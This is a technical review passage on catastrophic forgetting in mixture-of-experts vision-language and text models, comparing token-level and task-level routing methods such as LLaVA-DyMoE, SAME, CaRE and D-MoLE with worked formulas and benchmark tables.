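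### Why new experts attract old tokens

In the version that adds new experts for each task, the router gets a new row for each new expert, and training changes only these rows and the new experts. In the default setup in the supplement to *On Token's Dilemma*, each task adds 16 experts of rank 4, and each token uses the 16 highest-scoring experts trained so far. Because the new rows are trained only on new-task tokens, they don't learn to give low scores to old-task tokens. If a TextVQA question contains words or image patches like those in ScienceQA, a row that learns to give them high scores will also give high scores to similar ScienceQA tokens.

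Zhao and colleagues trained a model on ScienceQA and then on TextVQA to find out which tokens cause forgetting. During the second stage, they used router scores to sort tokens into new tokens, which scored clearly higher for the new experts, old tokens, which scored clearly higher for the old experts, and ambiguous tokens, which scored similarly for both. They then limited which tokens could train the new parts of the model.

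| Tokens that train the new experts | Learning of TextVQA | Forgetting of ScienceQA |
|---|---|---|
| All | Baseline | Baseline |
| Only new tokens | Strong | Very little |
| All except old tokens | Similar to baseline | Similar to baseline |
| Only ambiguous tokens | Little | Not prevented |

Excluding old tokens made almost no difference to forgetting, but excluding ambiguous tokens as well removed most of it. Ambiguous tokens therefore seem to be the main cause. The paper also attributes forgetting to old tokens, but this experiment provides little support for that claim.

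LLaVA-DyMoE, the method that Zhao and colleagues built on this finding, keeps ambiguous tokens away from the new experts during training. Let $a$ be the token's highest score for any old expert and $b$ its highest score for any new one. Their relative difference is

$$\delta = \frac{|b - a|}{\max(|a|, |b|)}.$$

A token goes to the new experts only if $b > a$ and $\delta$ exceeds a threshold, by default 20%. All other tokens go to the old, frozen experts. If the best old expert scores 2.0 and the best new one scores 2.3, the difference is 0.3/2.3 = 13%, so the token goes to the old experts. If the new expert scored 2.6, the difference would be 23% and the token would go to the new experts. A token sent to the old experts produces no gradient for the new experts through the main loss, so it can't train the new router rows to give similar tokens higher scores.

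A weakness of the rule is that adding the same constant to all of a token's scores changes $\delta$ but not the softmax. Adding 3 to scores of 2.0 and 2.6 gives 5.0 and 5.6, which lowers $\delta$ to 11%, below the threshold. In practice, the exact threshold mattered little. Thresholds between 10% and 50% gave final accuracies from 55.3% to 57.0% and BWT from −5.5 to −4.7. The highest threshold led to slightly more forgetting than the default, even though it sends more tokens to the old experts.

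The guidance reduced forgetting by 8.4 points but lowered accuracy just after learning by 4.7 points, so final accuracy rose by 3.7 points. Of the two further losses, the first discourages tokens from using old and new experts together, and the second encourages the use of new experts for new material. Zhao and colleagues credit the second with improving the learning of new tasks. By the calculation above, however, accuracy just after learning fell slightly when they added it, from 62.0% to 61.7%, and the benefit came from less forgetting.

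The method also improved BWT in a 13-billion-parameter model, from −14.2 to −4.6. Reversing the task order or sorting the tasks alphabetically changed BWT by less than 0.3 points.

### How much forgetting comes from the router

In *SAME*, Xie, Tang and colleagues (2026) tried to separate forgetting caused by overwritten experts from forgetting caused by changes in the router. They used the same vision-language model and benchmark, but with a fixed set of LoRA experts in the feed-forward layers, and every expert remained trainable.

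One test kept the experts and internal representations from after the first task, ScienceQA, and replaced only the router with later versions from training.

| Router taken after task | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drop in ScienceQA accuracy (%) | 0.8 | 1.1 | 1.4 | 1.6 | 1.5 | 2.1 | 1.3 |

The changed router alone therefore caused forgetting, but not much. For comparison, the unprotected baseline lost 11.9 points on ScienceQA over the whole sequence.

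This test probably understates the harm from routing drift in a model that has finished training, because the harm depends on what the wrong expert has learned. After the first task, every expert has trained only on ScienceQA, so even a misrouted token reaches an expert trained on that task. In Zhao and colleagues' growing model, a misrouted token reached an expert trained only on other tasks, and BWT was −16.7.

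The type of gate may also matter. Xie and colleagues describe gate weights as a softmax over all the experts, so a small change in a score changes the mixture only slightly, whereas with top-$k$ routing the same change can replace an expert. *PASs-MoE* (2026) found that top-$k$ routing did notably worse than a softmax-based mixture in sequential instruction tuning. Its method weights the experts by how strongly an input activates their low-rank matrices, so routing depends on the experts' weights instead of a separate router.

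In a second test, Xie and colleagues kept the experts from each later stage and retrained only the router on ScienceQA. This did not restore the original accuracy, though it would have if misrouting were the only problem. Accuracy generally declined as the experts trained on more tasks, so the experts themselves had lost some of the ability needed for ScienceQA.

Some of this loss came only from answer format. After training on TextVQA, whose answers are mostly in lower case, the baseline often answered ScienceQA questions with "a" instead of "A". Of the answers that were correct in meaning, 70.6% were counted as wrong only because of the letter's case. Accuracy rose after training on ImageNet, whose labels often begin with a capital, and fell after VizWiz, whose answers are mostly in lower case. The sharpest drops in the router-retraining test also came after TextVQA and VizWiz, so they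 may partly reflect the same change of format. In another task order, the baseline finished with 0% accuracy on ScienceQA, although 72.5% of its answers were correct in meaning.

Forgetting scores on CoIN therefore overstate how much knowledge the model loses. The model has still forgotten in a practical sense, because it fails the task if it no longer follows the required format.

The method that Xie and colleagues propose, also called SAME, limits changes to both the router and the experts without storing old examples. It records the average $C$ of $xx^\top$ over earlier inputs, which indicates how strongly they vary in each direction. If an update changes an expert's matrix by $\Delta W$, the expected squared change in its output on those inputs is

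$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert \Delta W x\rVert^2 = \operatorname{tr}(\Delta W\, C\, \Delta W^\top).$$

If old inputs have a mean square of 4 in one direction and 0.25 in another, an equal change does 16 times as much damage by this measure in the first direction. SAME multiplies each expert's update by an approximate inverse of $C$, which shrinks changes in directions where old inputs are large. It adjusts router updates similarly and temporarily freezes experts that mattered for earlier tasks but contribute little to the current one.

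Across the first seven tasks, average forgetting was 4.2 points with SAME and about 20 points with the baseline. In the baseline, ImageNet lost 60.8 points and the other six tasks lost 13.7 on average. In the paper's comparison of components, stabilising the router raised final accuracy from 50.6% to 61.3%, and protecting the experts raised it further to 65.9%. The router's large contribution here seems to contradict its small share in the first test. One explanation is that a stable router also controls which experts a new task overwrites. Another is that the 50.6% comes from the baseline's original publication, so other differences between the implementations may account for part of the gain.

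A much smaller experiment suggests that a learned router can fail completely. Vyas (2025), in *MoB*, trained four small networks as experts on five tasks, each of which was to tell two handwritten digits apart. With a learned router, final average accuracy was 19.5%, about what a model would score if it remembered only the last task. Assigning the data to experts at random gave 46.2%. Vyas concludes that the router forgot where to send the earlier digits. But the router may instead have sent every task to the same expert, with each new task overwriting the earlier ones, and the comparison doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

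### Many kinds of token on one route

A router that spreads tokens evenly across experts can still send very different tokens to the same expert. Training that expert on a later task can then make it worse at processing all of them. *Multi-Head Attention as a Source of Catastrophic Forgetting in MoE Transformers* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) traces this problem to the router's input, using experiments on text-only models from the Qwen3 family.

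Each head in an attention layer gathers different information from the other tokens. The layer combines the heads' results into one vector, which the router must use to make a single decision. Simple classifiers could predict the subject area, the author's stance, the word's frequency and its position from this vector, and each prediction depended mostly on a few heads. Chen and colleagues call a particular set of values for these properties a composition. One example is a common word near the start of a financial text.

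To measure how many compositions share a route, they used the effective number

$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{1}{\sum_c p_c^2},$$

where $p_c$ is the share of the old-task tokens on that route with composition $c$. Four equally common compositions give a value of 4. If one makes up 70% of the tokens and three others 10% each, the value is 1/0.52 ≈ 1.9. Routes with higher values had larger increases in old-task loss after further training.

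This is a correlation, and the proposed mechanism is only partly established. Average gradients for the same composition pointed in similar directions, while those for different compositions usually had cosine similarities near zero, so a small step for one composition would usually have little effect on another.

As a remedy, Chen and colleagues cut the vector into slices, one for each head, and give each slice its own router and experts. If each of eight slices goes to one of four experts, there are $4^8$ = 65,536 possible combinations. They trained the models on TRACE, a sequence of eight text tasks that includes stance detection, code and arithmetic.

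| Method | BWT, 0.6 billion parameters | BWT, 8 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| One LoRA adapter | −19.0 | −7.3 |
| LoRA experts with one router | −11.2 | −5.5 |
| O-LoRA, adapters kept at right angles | −8.1 | −5.4 |
| Separate routing for each head | −4.5 | −5.1 |

Head-wise routing reduced forgetting by more than half in the small model but by only 0.4 points in the large one, where the other methods also forgot much less. The ordinary MoE in the small model had only four experts, so Chen and colleagues also tested one with 26 experts, five of them active. It had as many total parameters as the head-wise version and a similar number of possible routes (65,780). Its BWT was −9.3, compared with −4.5 for head-wise routing, so most of head-wise routing's improvement did not come from extra capacity or more possible routes.

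In this matched comparison, head-wise routing raised average final accuracy from 43.1% to 46.7%, but about nine-tenths of that gain came from one task, FOMC. Accuracy on FOMC, which uses statements from the US central bank, rose from 40.5% to 67.3%.

### A theory with one expert per task

In *Theory on Mixture-of-Experts in Continual Learning*, Li, Lin and colleagues (2024) analyse a much simpler model in which they can calculate forgetting. Each expert is a linear function with $d$ weights. In every round, one of $N$ tasks arrives at random with $s$ examples, where $s < d$, so the data do not fully determine the weights. The chosen expert moves to the nearest weights that fit the new data exactly. On average, this reduces its squared distance from the task's true weights to a fraction $r = 1 - s/d$ of its previous value.

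With a single expert, let $S$ be the average squared length of the tasks' true weight vectors and $D$ the average squared distance between those of two randomly drawn tasks. In this notation, Li and colleagues' formula for the expected forgetting after round $t$ is

$$\mathbb{E}[F_t] = \frac{D - S}{t-1}\sum_{\tau=1}^{t-1}\left(r^\tau - r^t\right).$$

Forgetting grows with $D$, so it is worse when tasks require very different weights. The $S$ term reduces forgetting because the expert starts from zero and later rounds also move it closer to the weights that earlier tasks require.

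The formula appears to understate forgetting with one expert. With $r = 0.5$ and four tasks whose weight vectors are orthogonal and have length 1, $S = 1$ and $D = 1.5$. After the first round, the average squared error on the first task is 0.5. The second round keeps half of this error, 0.25, and adds half the average distance to the second task, 0.75. The error therefore rises to 1.0, so the forgetting is 0.5, but the formula gives 0.125. The formula matches this direct calculation if a task the expert has just learned is assigned the error of a randomly drawn task, but that error is too high. The formula also predicts that average forgetting with one expert vanishes over many rounds, whereas in the direct calculation it levels off at $(1-r)D$, which is 0.75 here.

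With $M$ experts, the exponents count only the rounds in which the relevant expert trained. If there are sufficiently more experts than tasks, each expert settles on one task after about $T_1 = M/\eta$ rounds, where $\eta$ is the router's learning rate. The experts then stop changing, so the total forgetting, which is the average multiplied by the number of earlier rounds, stays constant:

$$(t-1)\,\mathbb{E}[F_t] = (T_1-1)\,\mathbb{E}[F_{T_1}] \quad \text{for } t > T_1.$$

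If $T_1$ is 100, average forgetting at round 1,000 is about a tenth of its value at round 100. The average falls because no new forgetting occurs in the later rounds. Adding experts beyond this point lengthens the early phase without improving the result. If there are fewer experts than tasks, each expert serves a group of similar tasks, and some forgetting remains. The amount depends on how much the tasks within a group differ.

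The proof requires the router to stop updating. The router's loss rewards sending similar tasks to the same expert but also rewards spreading the load evenly, and continued training gradually makes its scores for all the experts almost equal. The router adds random noise to the scores so that it tries different experts. Once the gaps between scores are smaller than the noise, tasks go to the wrong experts, and training on those tasks overwrites what the experts had learned.

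The gaps and the noise scale with powers of $\sigma_0$, which measures how much the tasks differ. Leaving out constants, $\sigma_0 = 0.01$ gives noise of $\sigma_0^{1.25} \approx 0.003$. When the experts have specialised, the gap between experts for different tasks is $\sigma_0^{0.75} \approx 0.03$, ten times the noise. If training continues for about ten times as many rounds, the gap shrinks to $\sigma_0^{1.75} \approx 0.0003$, a tenth of the noise. Li and colleagues therefore freeze the router permanently once the experts have specialised. In simulations with six tasks and up to 20 experts, this reduced forgetting almost to zero, whereas forgetting fluctuated widely if the router kept training.

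In *ROTE*, Zhu, Qiang and colleagues (2026) tried a milder form of this idea by updating the router less often than the experts in a model that outlines structures in medical images. This change alone raised their retention score only from 97.10 to 97.12. Combining it with a router designed to change more locally raised the score to 97.70.

The theory describes task-level routing. Its router adds up the scores of all the examples in a round and sends the whole dataset to one expert, although it infers the task from the data rather than from a label. The result is therefore weak evidence about a token-level router, which can spread one task over all the experts. The model also has no shared layers, which are one source of forgetting. Its tasks keep returning, so the router trains on all of them before it stops learning. In CoIN each task appears only once, so a router that stopped learning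 after the third task would never learn where to send the fourth.

### Why routers hold up in continual pre-training

Evidence from large text models seems to contradict the idea that token-level routers are fragile. In *Continual Pre-training of MoEs*, Thérien, Joseph and colleagues (2025) first trained four MoE models and one dense model on 400 billion tokens of English web text. The MoE models had about 2 billion parameters, of which 500 million were active. The researchers then trained each model on another 200 billion tokens of either German text or computer code, mixed with some of the original English. They also trained new models on all the data together, which took three times as much computation as the second stage.

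| Second stage | Model | English benchmarks, continued training | English benchmarks, full retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| German | Dense | 48.2 | 48.4 |
| German | MoE | 53.6 | 53.9 |
| Code | Dense | 49.2 | 49.6 |
| Code | MoE | 53.7 | 54.8 |

The MoE model performed close to a fully retrained one, though its gap after training on code was larger than the dense model's. The load across experts stayed fairly even on both old and new data. Thérien and colleagues conclude that MoE models withstand a change of data about as well as dense ones.

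An even load does not show that the same tokens still go to the same experts. *Data Schedules and Learning Rate Schedules Should Be Designed Together* (2026) compared abrupt and gradual changes in the training data of MoE language models. After an abrupt change, the load became more even, but the ranking of experts by load changed substantially, with some busy experts falling and little-used ones rising. Introducing the new data gradually preserved more of the ranking, but in CoIN every change of task is abrupt.

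Replay, which mixes old data into later training, explains part of the difference from CoIN. English made up 40% of the data in the German stage (80 billion tokens) and 30% in the code stage (60 billion tokens). Training on these examples keeps correcting the router, the experts and the shared layers. Replay also helped on CoIN, where a small buffer of old examples improved LLaVA-DyMoE's BWT from −4.7 to −1.6. But replay cannot be the whole explanation, because Thérien and colleagues found that the MoE models were robust even without it, although the models forgot more.

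The amount of earlier training also differs greatly. Thérien and colleagues' routers had processed 400 billion tokens before the data changed. In the CoIN experiments, the routers and LoRA experts were new, and their first task had only 12,726 training examples. A router with so little training has probably not learned to divide tokens in a way that suits many kinds of input.

The old and new data are also more alike in continual pre-training than in CoIN. German and code are very different from English prose, but the task is still to predict the next token, and the model can use the same tokeniser. In CoIN, the required answer changes from an option letter to a phrase and later to coordinates. Scoring by exact answers also counts a small change, such as a lower-case letter, as a complete failure, whereas the average loss on text changes gradually.

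Token-level routing did not make forgetting worse in either set of results. Thérien and colleagues judged robustness by comparison with a dense model, and their MoE models forgot no more than that baseline. In CoIN, the fixed MoE also forgot no more than the single adapter, but token-level routing offered little protection against forgetting.

Keeping the load even across experts may increase forgetting. *Rethinking MoE Load Balancing as Feedback Control* (2026) continued training the text-only OLMoE on computer code. Without balancing, the load started even but became uneven after the data changed. A balancing loss only partly restored the balance. Two methods that adjust a bias for each expert balanced the load much better, but they also made the model forget more of its earlier data because they pushed tokens to experts that the router would not have chosen.

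### What task-level routing removes

Task-level routing can remove routing drift entirely if the model receives the correct task label, because changes to the shared layers alter a token's vector but not the label. A learned task-level router still has a weight matrix that all tasks share, so training on a new task could change an old task's scores. The developer can keep the old task's routing fixed by storing its choice of experts in each layer.

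A mixture-of-experts model prevents overwriting only if later tasks do not train the old task's experts. Eight tasks that each use two of eight experts must share some of them, and later training can overwrite a shared expert just as it can a dense layer. The developer can freeze the old experts and add new ones, but under token-level routing this still left a backward transfer (BWT) of −16.7, because the router sent some of the old tasks' tokens to the new experts. Under task-level routing, an old task's tokens never reach the new experts.

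Whichever router is used, the shared layers still change with every task if they remain trainable. Zhao and colleagues froze the pretrained model, so their results do not show how much forgetting these layers would cause if trained. Freezing them avoids the problem but leaves less of the model to train on each new task.

If the shared layers and old experts are frozen and the task label is correct, an input from an old task passes through the same weights as before, so its output is identical and backward transfer (BWT) is zero. But the old task can't benefit from anything the model learns later, and the number of stored experts grows with the number of tasks.

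An experiment with LLaVA-DyMoE in the supplement to *On Token's Dilemma* comes close to this case. A task-level router first selects which experts each task may use, and the token-level router then chooses among them. Backward transfer (BWT) improved from −4.7 to −1.7, while accuracy just after learning each task stayed at about 61.7%. Most of the gain in final accuracy came from RefCOCO, where accuracy rose from 9.3% to 24.5%.

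*Scaling Continual Learning to 300+ Tasks with Bi-Level Routing Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) also found that replacing separate routers with one shared router, which widened for each task, sharply reduced performance on a sequence of 100 image classification tasks. The same change removed the components that selected a router for each input, so sharing the router may not be the only cause of the drop.

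In the frozen LLaVA-DyMoE model, the remaining 1.7 points probably come largely from inputs that the task-level router assigned to the wrong task.

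## How new tasks are added to a trained model

Freezing the weights that an old task uses protects the task only if its inputs keep reaching them. Methods for adding tasks therefore differ mainly in how they route each input to the right experts as the number of experts grows.

### Adding a task under task-level routing

The developer freezes the pretrained model and the old experts, trains a new expert on the new task's data, and records which expert belongs to which task. When an input arrives, the system reads or infers its task and runs the matching expert. If the task is identified correctly, the outputs for inputs from old tasks do not change.

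If users don't supply labels, the system will sometimes infer the wrong task. Let $p$ be the share of inputs whose task it identifies correctly, and let $a_{\text{right}}$ and $a_{\text{wrong}}$ be the accuracies with the right and the wrong expert. The overall accuracy is

$$a = p\,a_{\text{right}} + (1-p)\,a_{\text{wrong}}.$$

Adding a task can lower accuracy on old tasks even when none of their weights change, because the system has one more task it can mistake them for. For example, if accuracy is 80% with the right expert and 30% with a wrong one, identifying the task correctly 95% of the time gives an overall accuracy of 0.95 × 80 + 0.05 × 30 = 77.5%. Identifying it correctly 80% of the time gives 70%. The backward transfer (BWT) metric counts this drop as forgetting.

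*LLaVA-CMoE* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) measured this cost on CoIN, the sequence of eight vision-language tasks. The method gives each task its own router, which chooses experts token by token and stays frozen after training. It selects the router for each input using autoencoders, small networks that compress a vector and then reconstruct it. Each task has its own autoencoder, trained on the vectors that the frozen pretrained model produces for that task's inputs. A new input goes to the router of the task whose autoencoder reconstructs its vector best, relative to that task's usual score.

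| Task | Accuracy just after learning | Final accuracy, inferred router | Final accuracy, last task's router |
|---|---|---|---|
| ScienceQA | 79.0 | 77.6 | 73.0 |
| TextVQA | 59.9 | 58.2 | 46.8 |
| ImageNet | 96.9 | 94.5 | 29.7 |
| GQA | 56.4 | 48.9 | 41.8 |
| VizWiz | 57.4 | 55.5 | 44.3 |
| RefCOCO | 25.6 | 23.4 | 9.9 |
| VQAv2 | 65.2 | 56.4 | 55.1 |
| OCR-VQA | 62.0 | 59.4 | 62.0 |

Because the old experts and routers were frozen, the drop from the first column of scores to the second must come from choosing the wrong router. The clearest evidence is OCR-VQA, which lost 2.6 points when the system had to infer the task, even though it was the last task and no later training could have overwritten it. GQA and VQAv2 lost the most, 7.5 and 8.8 points. Both ask general questions about photographs, so the system probably confused them with similar tasks.

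A single figure for identification accuracy can hide such differences. *Beyond Disjoint Tasks*, an Amazon study by Xu, Su and colleagues, compared several ways of choosing one adapter for a whole input. On CoIN, picking the task with the nearest average embedding identified the correct task for 90.0% of inputs and gave a task accuracy of 58.3%. The study's own router identified 99.8% and gave 70.2%. By the formula, a 9.8-point improvement in identification can add at most 9.8 points of accuracy, even if the wrong adapter never answers correctly, but accuracy rose by 11.9 points. A likely reason is that the identification figure pools all inputs, while the accuracy figure gives every task equal weight. Misrouting an entire small task would then barely affect the identification figure but would considerably lower the accuracy figure.

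Some inputs belong to none of the trained tasks. *Dynamic Mixture of Curriculum LoRA Experts for Continual Multimodal Instruction Tuning* (Ge, Wang and colleagues, 2025) handles them with a method called D-MoLE, which also trains an autoencoder for each task but sets a limit on the reconstruction error. An input within the limit for several tasks uses the experts of the two tasks with the lowest error, and an input outside every limit uses only the pretrained model.

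After the model was trained on nine tasks, its score on MME, a general vision-language benchmark, fell from 1,877 to 1,755, compared with 1,513 after ordinary sequential training. The model's score would not have changed if every general question had gone to the pretrained model, so some of these questions must have activated the new experts.

### Adding a task under token-level routing

With a token-level router, the developer freezes the old experts and their router rows, then adds new experts with their own rows. The router can still send tokens from old tasks to the new experts. The output for an old-task input is certain to stay the same only if no new expert enters the top $k$ for any of the input's tokens in any layer.

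A router that mixes all its experts with a softmax gives an even weaker guarantee. Two experts with scores of 2 and 1 have weights of 0.73 and 0.27. Adding a third expert with a score of 0 reduces those weights to 0.67 and 0.24, even though the new expert ranks last.

LLaVA-DyMoE limits this problem by controlling which tokens train the new rows. Mohta, Ak and colleagues (2025), in *Routing-Based Continual Learning for Multimodal Large Language Models*, instead train each expert and its row of the router separately from all the others. For a new task $i$, they first train a LoRA adapter $B_iA_i$ on that task's data alone, in the linear layers of the frozen language model. They then freeze the adapter and train a routing vector $v_i$ for each layer, using the same data for 100 steps:

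$$y = W_0x + \sigma(v_i \cdot x)\,B_iA_ix.$$

The function $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The vector $v_i$ starts at zero, so the adapter begins at half strength, and training raises $v_i \cdot x$ on inputs where the adapter helps. When the finished model runs, each token goes to the adapter with the highest $v_j \cdot x$. No step requires data or weights from another task, so different teams could train the adapters at the same time and combine them later.

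The drawback is that the model compares routing vectors that were trained separately. Suppose a token from task 1 has the vector (2, 1), and the routing vectors are (2, 1) for task 1 and (2, −1) for task 2. The scores are 5 and 3, and the token goes to the right adapter. If the second routing vector were twice as long, the scores would be 5 and 6, and the token would go to the wrong adapter. Using the same number of training steps for each task may keep the lengths similar, but the method does not enforce this.

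The routes continued to work well over a short sequence of tasks. Mohta and colleagues trained InternVL2 models in sequence on captioning, judging whether an image supports a sentence (SNLI-VE), detecting hateful memes and classifying films by genre. The last two columns show scores for general abilities that were not part of the sequence. All results are for the 8-billion-parameter model.

| Method | Captions | SNLI-VE | Memes | Film genres | ChartQA | DocVQA |
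|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained model | 0.889 | 70.2 | 65.4 | 54.5 | 72.6 | 89.7 |
| Sequential training | 1.258 | 65.4 | 52.1 | 64.8 | 48.5 | 74.3 |
| Averaging separately trained weights | 1.272 | 71.3 | 68.7 | 66.9 | 70.6 | 87.2 |
| Joint training | 1.374 | 84.7 | 78.3 | 65.4 | 68.2 | 86.5 |
| Separate adapters with token-level routing | 1.350 | 83.3 | 76.8 | 67.4 | 73.1 | 89.3 |

Routing scored slightly below joint training on three of the four tasks and above it on film genres. It also preserved the general abilities better. Good routing explains only part of this, because each token passes through one adapter at full strength even if it belongs to none of the four tasks. Used on their own, the adapters kept ChartQA scores within 1.2 points of the pretrained model's, so poor routing did little harm there.

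For the smaller 2-billion-parameter model, joint training took 28.7 GPU hours and routing took 10.6. The joint figure appears to include retraining on all the data so far each time a task arrives. At about 2.5 hours per task, runs on one, two, three and four tasks add up to 25 hours, while a single run on all four would take about 10. Routing therefore saves time when tasks arrive at different times and the model must be up to date after each one. In D-MoLE's comparison with a single joint run on nine tasks, the times were almost equal, at 12.4 and 12.8 hours.

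### Transfer between text and image experts

Token-level routing lets an input use adapters from several tasks. In the smaller InternVL2 model, adding an adapter trained on XNLI, a text-only test of whether one sentence follows from another, raised accuracy on SNLI-VE from 80.3% to 81.2%. Adding an unrelated adapter for charts had left accuracy at 80.3%.

A second experiment combined an adapter trained on text-only mathematics with one trained on mathematics with images. The test, MGSM, has written problems without images. On the English problems, the text adapter alone scored 78%, the image-and-text adapter alone scored 62%, and the two combined with routing scored 82%. On the Chinese problems, the scores were 62%, 58% and 64%, respectively. An adapter trained partly on images can therefore help with text, although the gains are small and come from single runs.

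This transfer happens only at inference. During training, each adapter starts from the pretrained model and cannot build on earlier adapters, which Mohta and colleagues describe as a limitation.

They also compared their method with MR-LoRA, which uses a separate first pass to choose one adapter for the whole input, an approach close to task-level routing with inferred tasks. On five specialised domains, from remote sensing to finance, the two methods averaged 69.7% and 69.6%. A shared set of LoRA experts and a router, trained on one domain after another, averaged 54.8%. In this test, keeping the tasks' training separate mattered far more than whether the model chose adapters per token or per input.

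### Choosing a router first

Finding the right expert becomes harder with hundreds of tasks. *Scaling Continual Learning to 300+ Tasks with Bi-Level Routing Mixture-of-Experts* describes CaRE, an image classification method that makes this choice in two stages. For each new task, CaRE adds three components to every layer: an expert, a router over all the experts so far, and a small classifier for the task's own classes. It keeps the old components frozen.

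CaRE first runs all the small classifiers and measures how uncertain each one is. If classifier $t$ gives class $j$ the probability $s_{t,j}$, its entropy is

$$H_t = -\sum_j s_{t,j} \log s_{t,j}.$$

CaRE selects the routers of the two tasks with the lowest entropy. For example, probabilities of 0.90, 0.05 and 0.05 give an entropy of 0.39, while 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3 give 1.09. Each selected router then picks three experts. A shared expert, which changes only slowly after the first task, processes every image. Both selections use a single summary token, so all of an image's tokens take the same route within a layer, which this report calls sentence-level routing.

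Comparing raw entropies favours tasks with few classes. In the longest test, the first task had 100 classes and the other 300 tasks had three each. The entropy of a three-class prediction cannot exceed 1.10, whereas that of a 100-class prediction can reach 4.61, so the first task's classifier must be fairly confident before CaRE selects that task's router.

After 100 tasks, CaRE's accuracy was 68.3%, compared with 64.3% for the next best method. After 200 tasks, the figures were 67.5% and 63.5%. With one shared router, accuracy after 100 tasks was 44.0%. Identifying the task once for the whole network, instead of in every layer, gave an accuracy of 58.3%.

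The share of images for which one of the two selected routers belonged to the correct task fell as tasks accumulated:

| Layer | After 10 tasks | After 100 tasks | After 301 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 55.0% | 33.5% | 27.4% |
| 6 | 65.2% | 46.8% | 40.3% |
| 9 | 80.5% | 71.3% | 66.8% |
| 12 | 92.3% | 85.1% | 80.6% |

Mistakes in early layers probably matter less, because the features there, such as edges and textures, are useful for many tasks. CaRE can also route an old task's images differently after learning new tasks, because a later task's router may be more confident about them. The paper presents this as an advantage, because the old task can then use knowledge the model gained later.

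The method would need changes to work in a vision-language model. Captioning and question-answering tasks have no fixed list of classes, so there is no simple equivalent of the small classifiers.

### When and where to add experts

Adding experts to every layer for every task wastes memory if the existing experts already suit the new task. LLaVA-CMoE tests this before the main training. It adds a trial expert to each layer, trains the trial experts and a copy of the previous task's router on a small sample of the new data, and then counts how often the router uses each expert. A layer receives a new permanent expert if its trial expert's use exceeds

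$$\text{mean} - 0.8 \times \text{standard deviation},$$

where both figures cover all the experts in the layer. Suppose three old experts receive 30%, 28% and 18% of the tokens and the trial expert receives 24%. The mean is 25% and the standard deviation 4.6%, so the threshold is about 21% and the layer gets a new expert. The threshold lies below the mean, which means that a trial expert can pass with less than average use.

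Zhao and colleagues compared this rule with two simpler ones. Accuracy just after learning averaged 63.4% when they added new experts to every layer, 62.8% when they used the trial experts to select layers, and 60.8% when they picked the same number of layers at random. Selecting layers with the trial experts used between 50% and 84% as many parameters as adding experts to every layer, depending on the task.

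The number of experts per layer can matter more than their position. With one new expert in each selected layer, accuracy on RefCOCO was 25.6%. It rose to 35.1% with four and 41.5% with eight. ScienceQA gained only 3 points from the same increase. The developer has to set the number of experts for each task, because it can't be determined from the trial experts.

D-MoLE chooses which layers get new experts without any trial training. It runs about 1% of the new task's data once through the pretrained model and measures the length of the loss gradient in each layer. It then divides a fixed budget of new experts between the language model and the vision encoder in proportion to their overall gradient lengths. For example, if the language model's overall length is 6 and the vision encoder's is 2, the language model gets 18 of 24 experts and the vision encoder gets 6. Within each part, the experts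 go to the layers with the longest gradients.

This takes little compute, but a long gradient shows only that small changes to a layer would affect the loss strongly. The layer may not need extra capacity. Ge and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, two different tasks will have different gradient lengths in at least one layer, but they don't prove that adding experts to the layers with the longest gradients gives the best results. D-MoLE measures the pretrained model without its added experts, so the measurement can't show whether an earlier task's expert already provides what the new task needs, though D-MoLE does activate the expert of the most similar earlier task while training on the new task.

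D-MoLE finished with an average score of 82.2 on nine captioning, question-answering and object-localisation tasks, close to joint training at 83.2 and well above sequential training at 55.3. The average mixes percentages with caption scores that can exceed 100, so captioning influences it heavily. D-MoLE beat joint training on questions about diagrams (93.1 against 87.9) but did worse on captions for ordinary photographs (78.3 against 86.1). Performance fell sharply when Ge and colleagues spread the experts evenly over the layers and removed task-level routing, but this test does not separate the effect of placement from that of routing.

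### Sharing experts between related tasks

Strict isolation stops a new task from improving an old task's experts, even when the two tasks are closely related. In *CP-MoE*, Liu, Nguyen and Salim (2026) instead keep a fixed set of experts that all tasks train, and try to direct each task to suitable ones.

For each new task, CP-MoE first trains a temporary expert on a small sample while everything else stays frozen. It compares the temporary expert's outputs with those of each permanent expert to get a similarity $h$ between 0 and 1, then adds $0.2h$ to the permanent expert's router score. This addition is deliberately small, so it changes which expert is chosen only when the original scores are close. For example, if two experts have scores of 1.0 and 0.9 and similarities of 0.2 and 0.9, the adjusted scores are 1.04 and 1.08, so the token goes to the second expert.

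CP-MoE also uses the temporary expert to identify which weights matter for the task, which are those whose changes lowered the loss most relative to how far they moved. It then discards the temporary expert and penalises later changes to the corresponding weights of the permanent experts, most strongly in those similar to the temporary one. This assumes that weights in the same position do the same job in different experts. The same row can play different roles in two LoRA experts of the same shape, so the penalty may partly work by discouraging change in general.

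Liu and colleagues tested CP-MoE on LLaVA-1.5 with VQA v2, split into ten types of question, such as counting, colours and locations. Final accuracy averaged 62.3%, compared with 60.8% for an earlier MoE method, and forgetting averaged 0.35 points, compared with 1.77. All ten tasks came from one dataset of questions about photographs, so they differed less than the tasks in CoIN, and the method could share more of what it learned between them.

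The evidence that sharing helps with unseen tasks comes from text-only experiments with Llama 2. After training on eight tasks, CP-MoE scored 35.8 on seven new ones, compared with 33.8 for the best alternative. With another task order, the scores were 35.9 and 33.6. On the trained tasks, CP-MoE was slightly ahead in one order and slightly behind in the other. Removing the load-balancing loss lowered the average on trained tasks from 50.8 to 46.0 because the router stopped using some experts. In MoME and MoCLE, by contrast, balancing disrupted specialisation.

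Xu and colleagues train a separate adapter for each task and merge some of them later. Their method, SOCiaL, fits a Gaussian mixture, a weighted sum of bell-shaped distributions, to each task's image and text embeddings. It then measures how much of each task's data the other task's mixture covers. If coverage is high in both directions, SOCiaL merges the two adapters. If it is high in only one direction, one task is roughly a subset of the other, and SOCiaL keeps their adapters separate.

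Merging two LoRA adapters by averaging their $A$ matrices and their $B$ matrices separately can destroy what both adapters learned. For example, if the matrices are single numbers, with $B_1 = 1$, $A_1 = 2$ and $B_2 = -1$, $A_2 = -2$, both adapters have the product 2 and so do the same thing. But the $A$s and the $B$s each average to 0, so the merged adapter does nothing. SOCiaL instead averages the products, which gives 2, and splits the result into two thin matrices. It then trains the merged adapter briefly on the new task's data, with a penalty for moving far from the merged weights.

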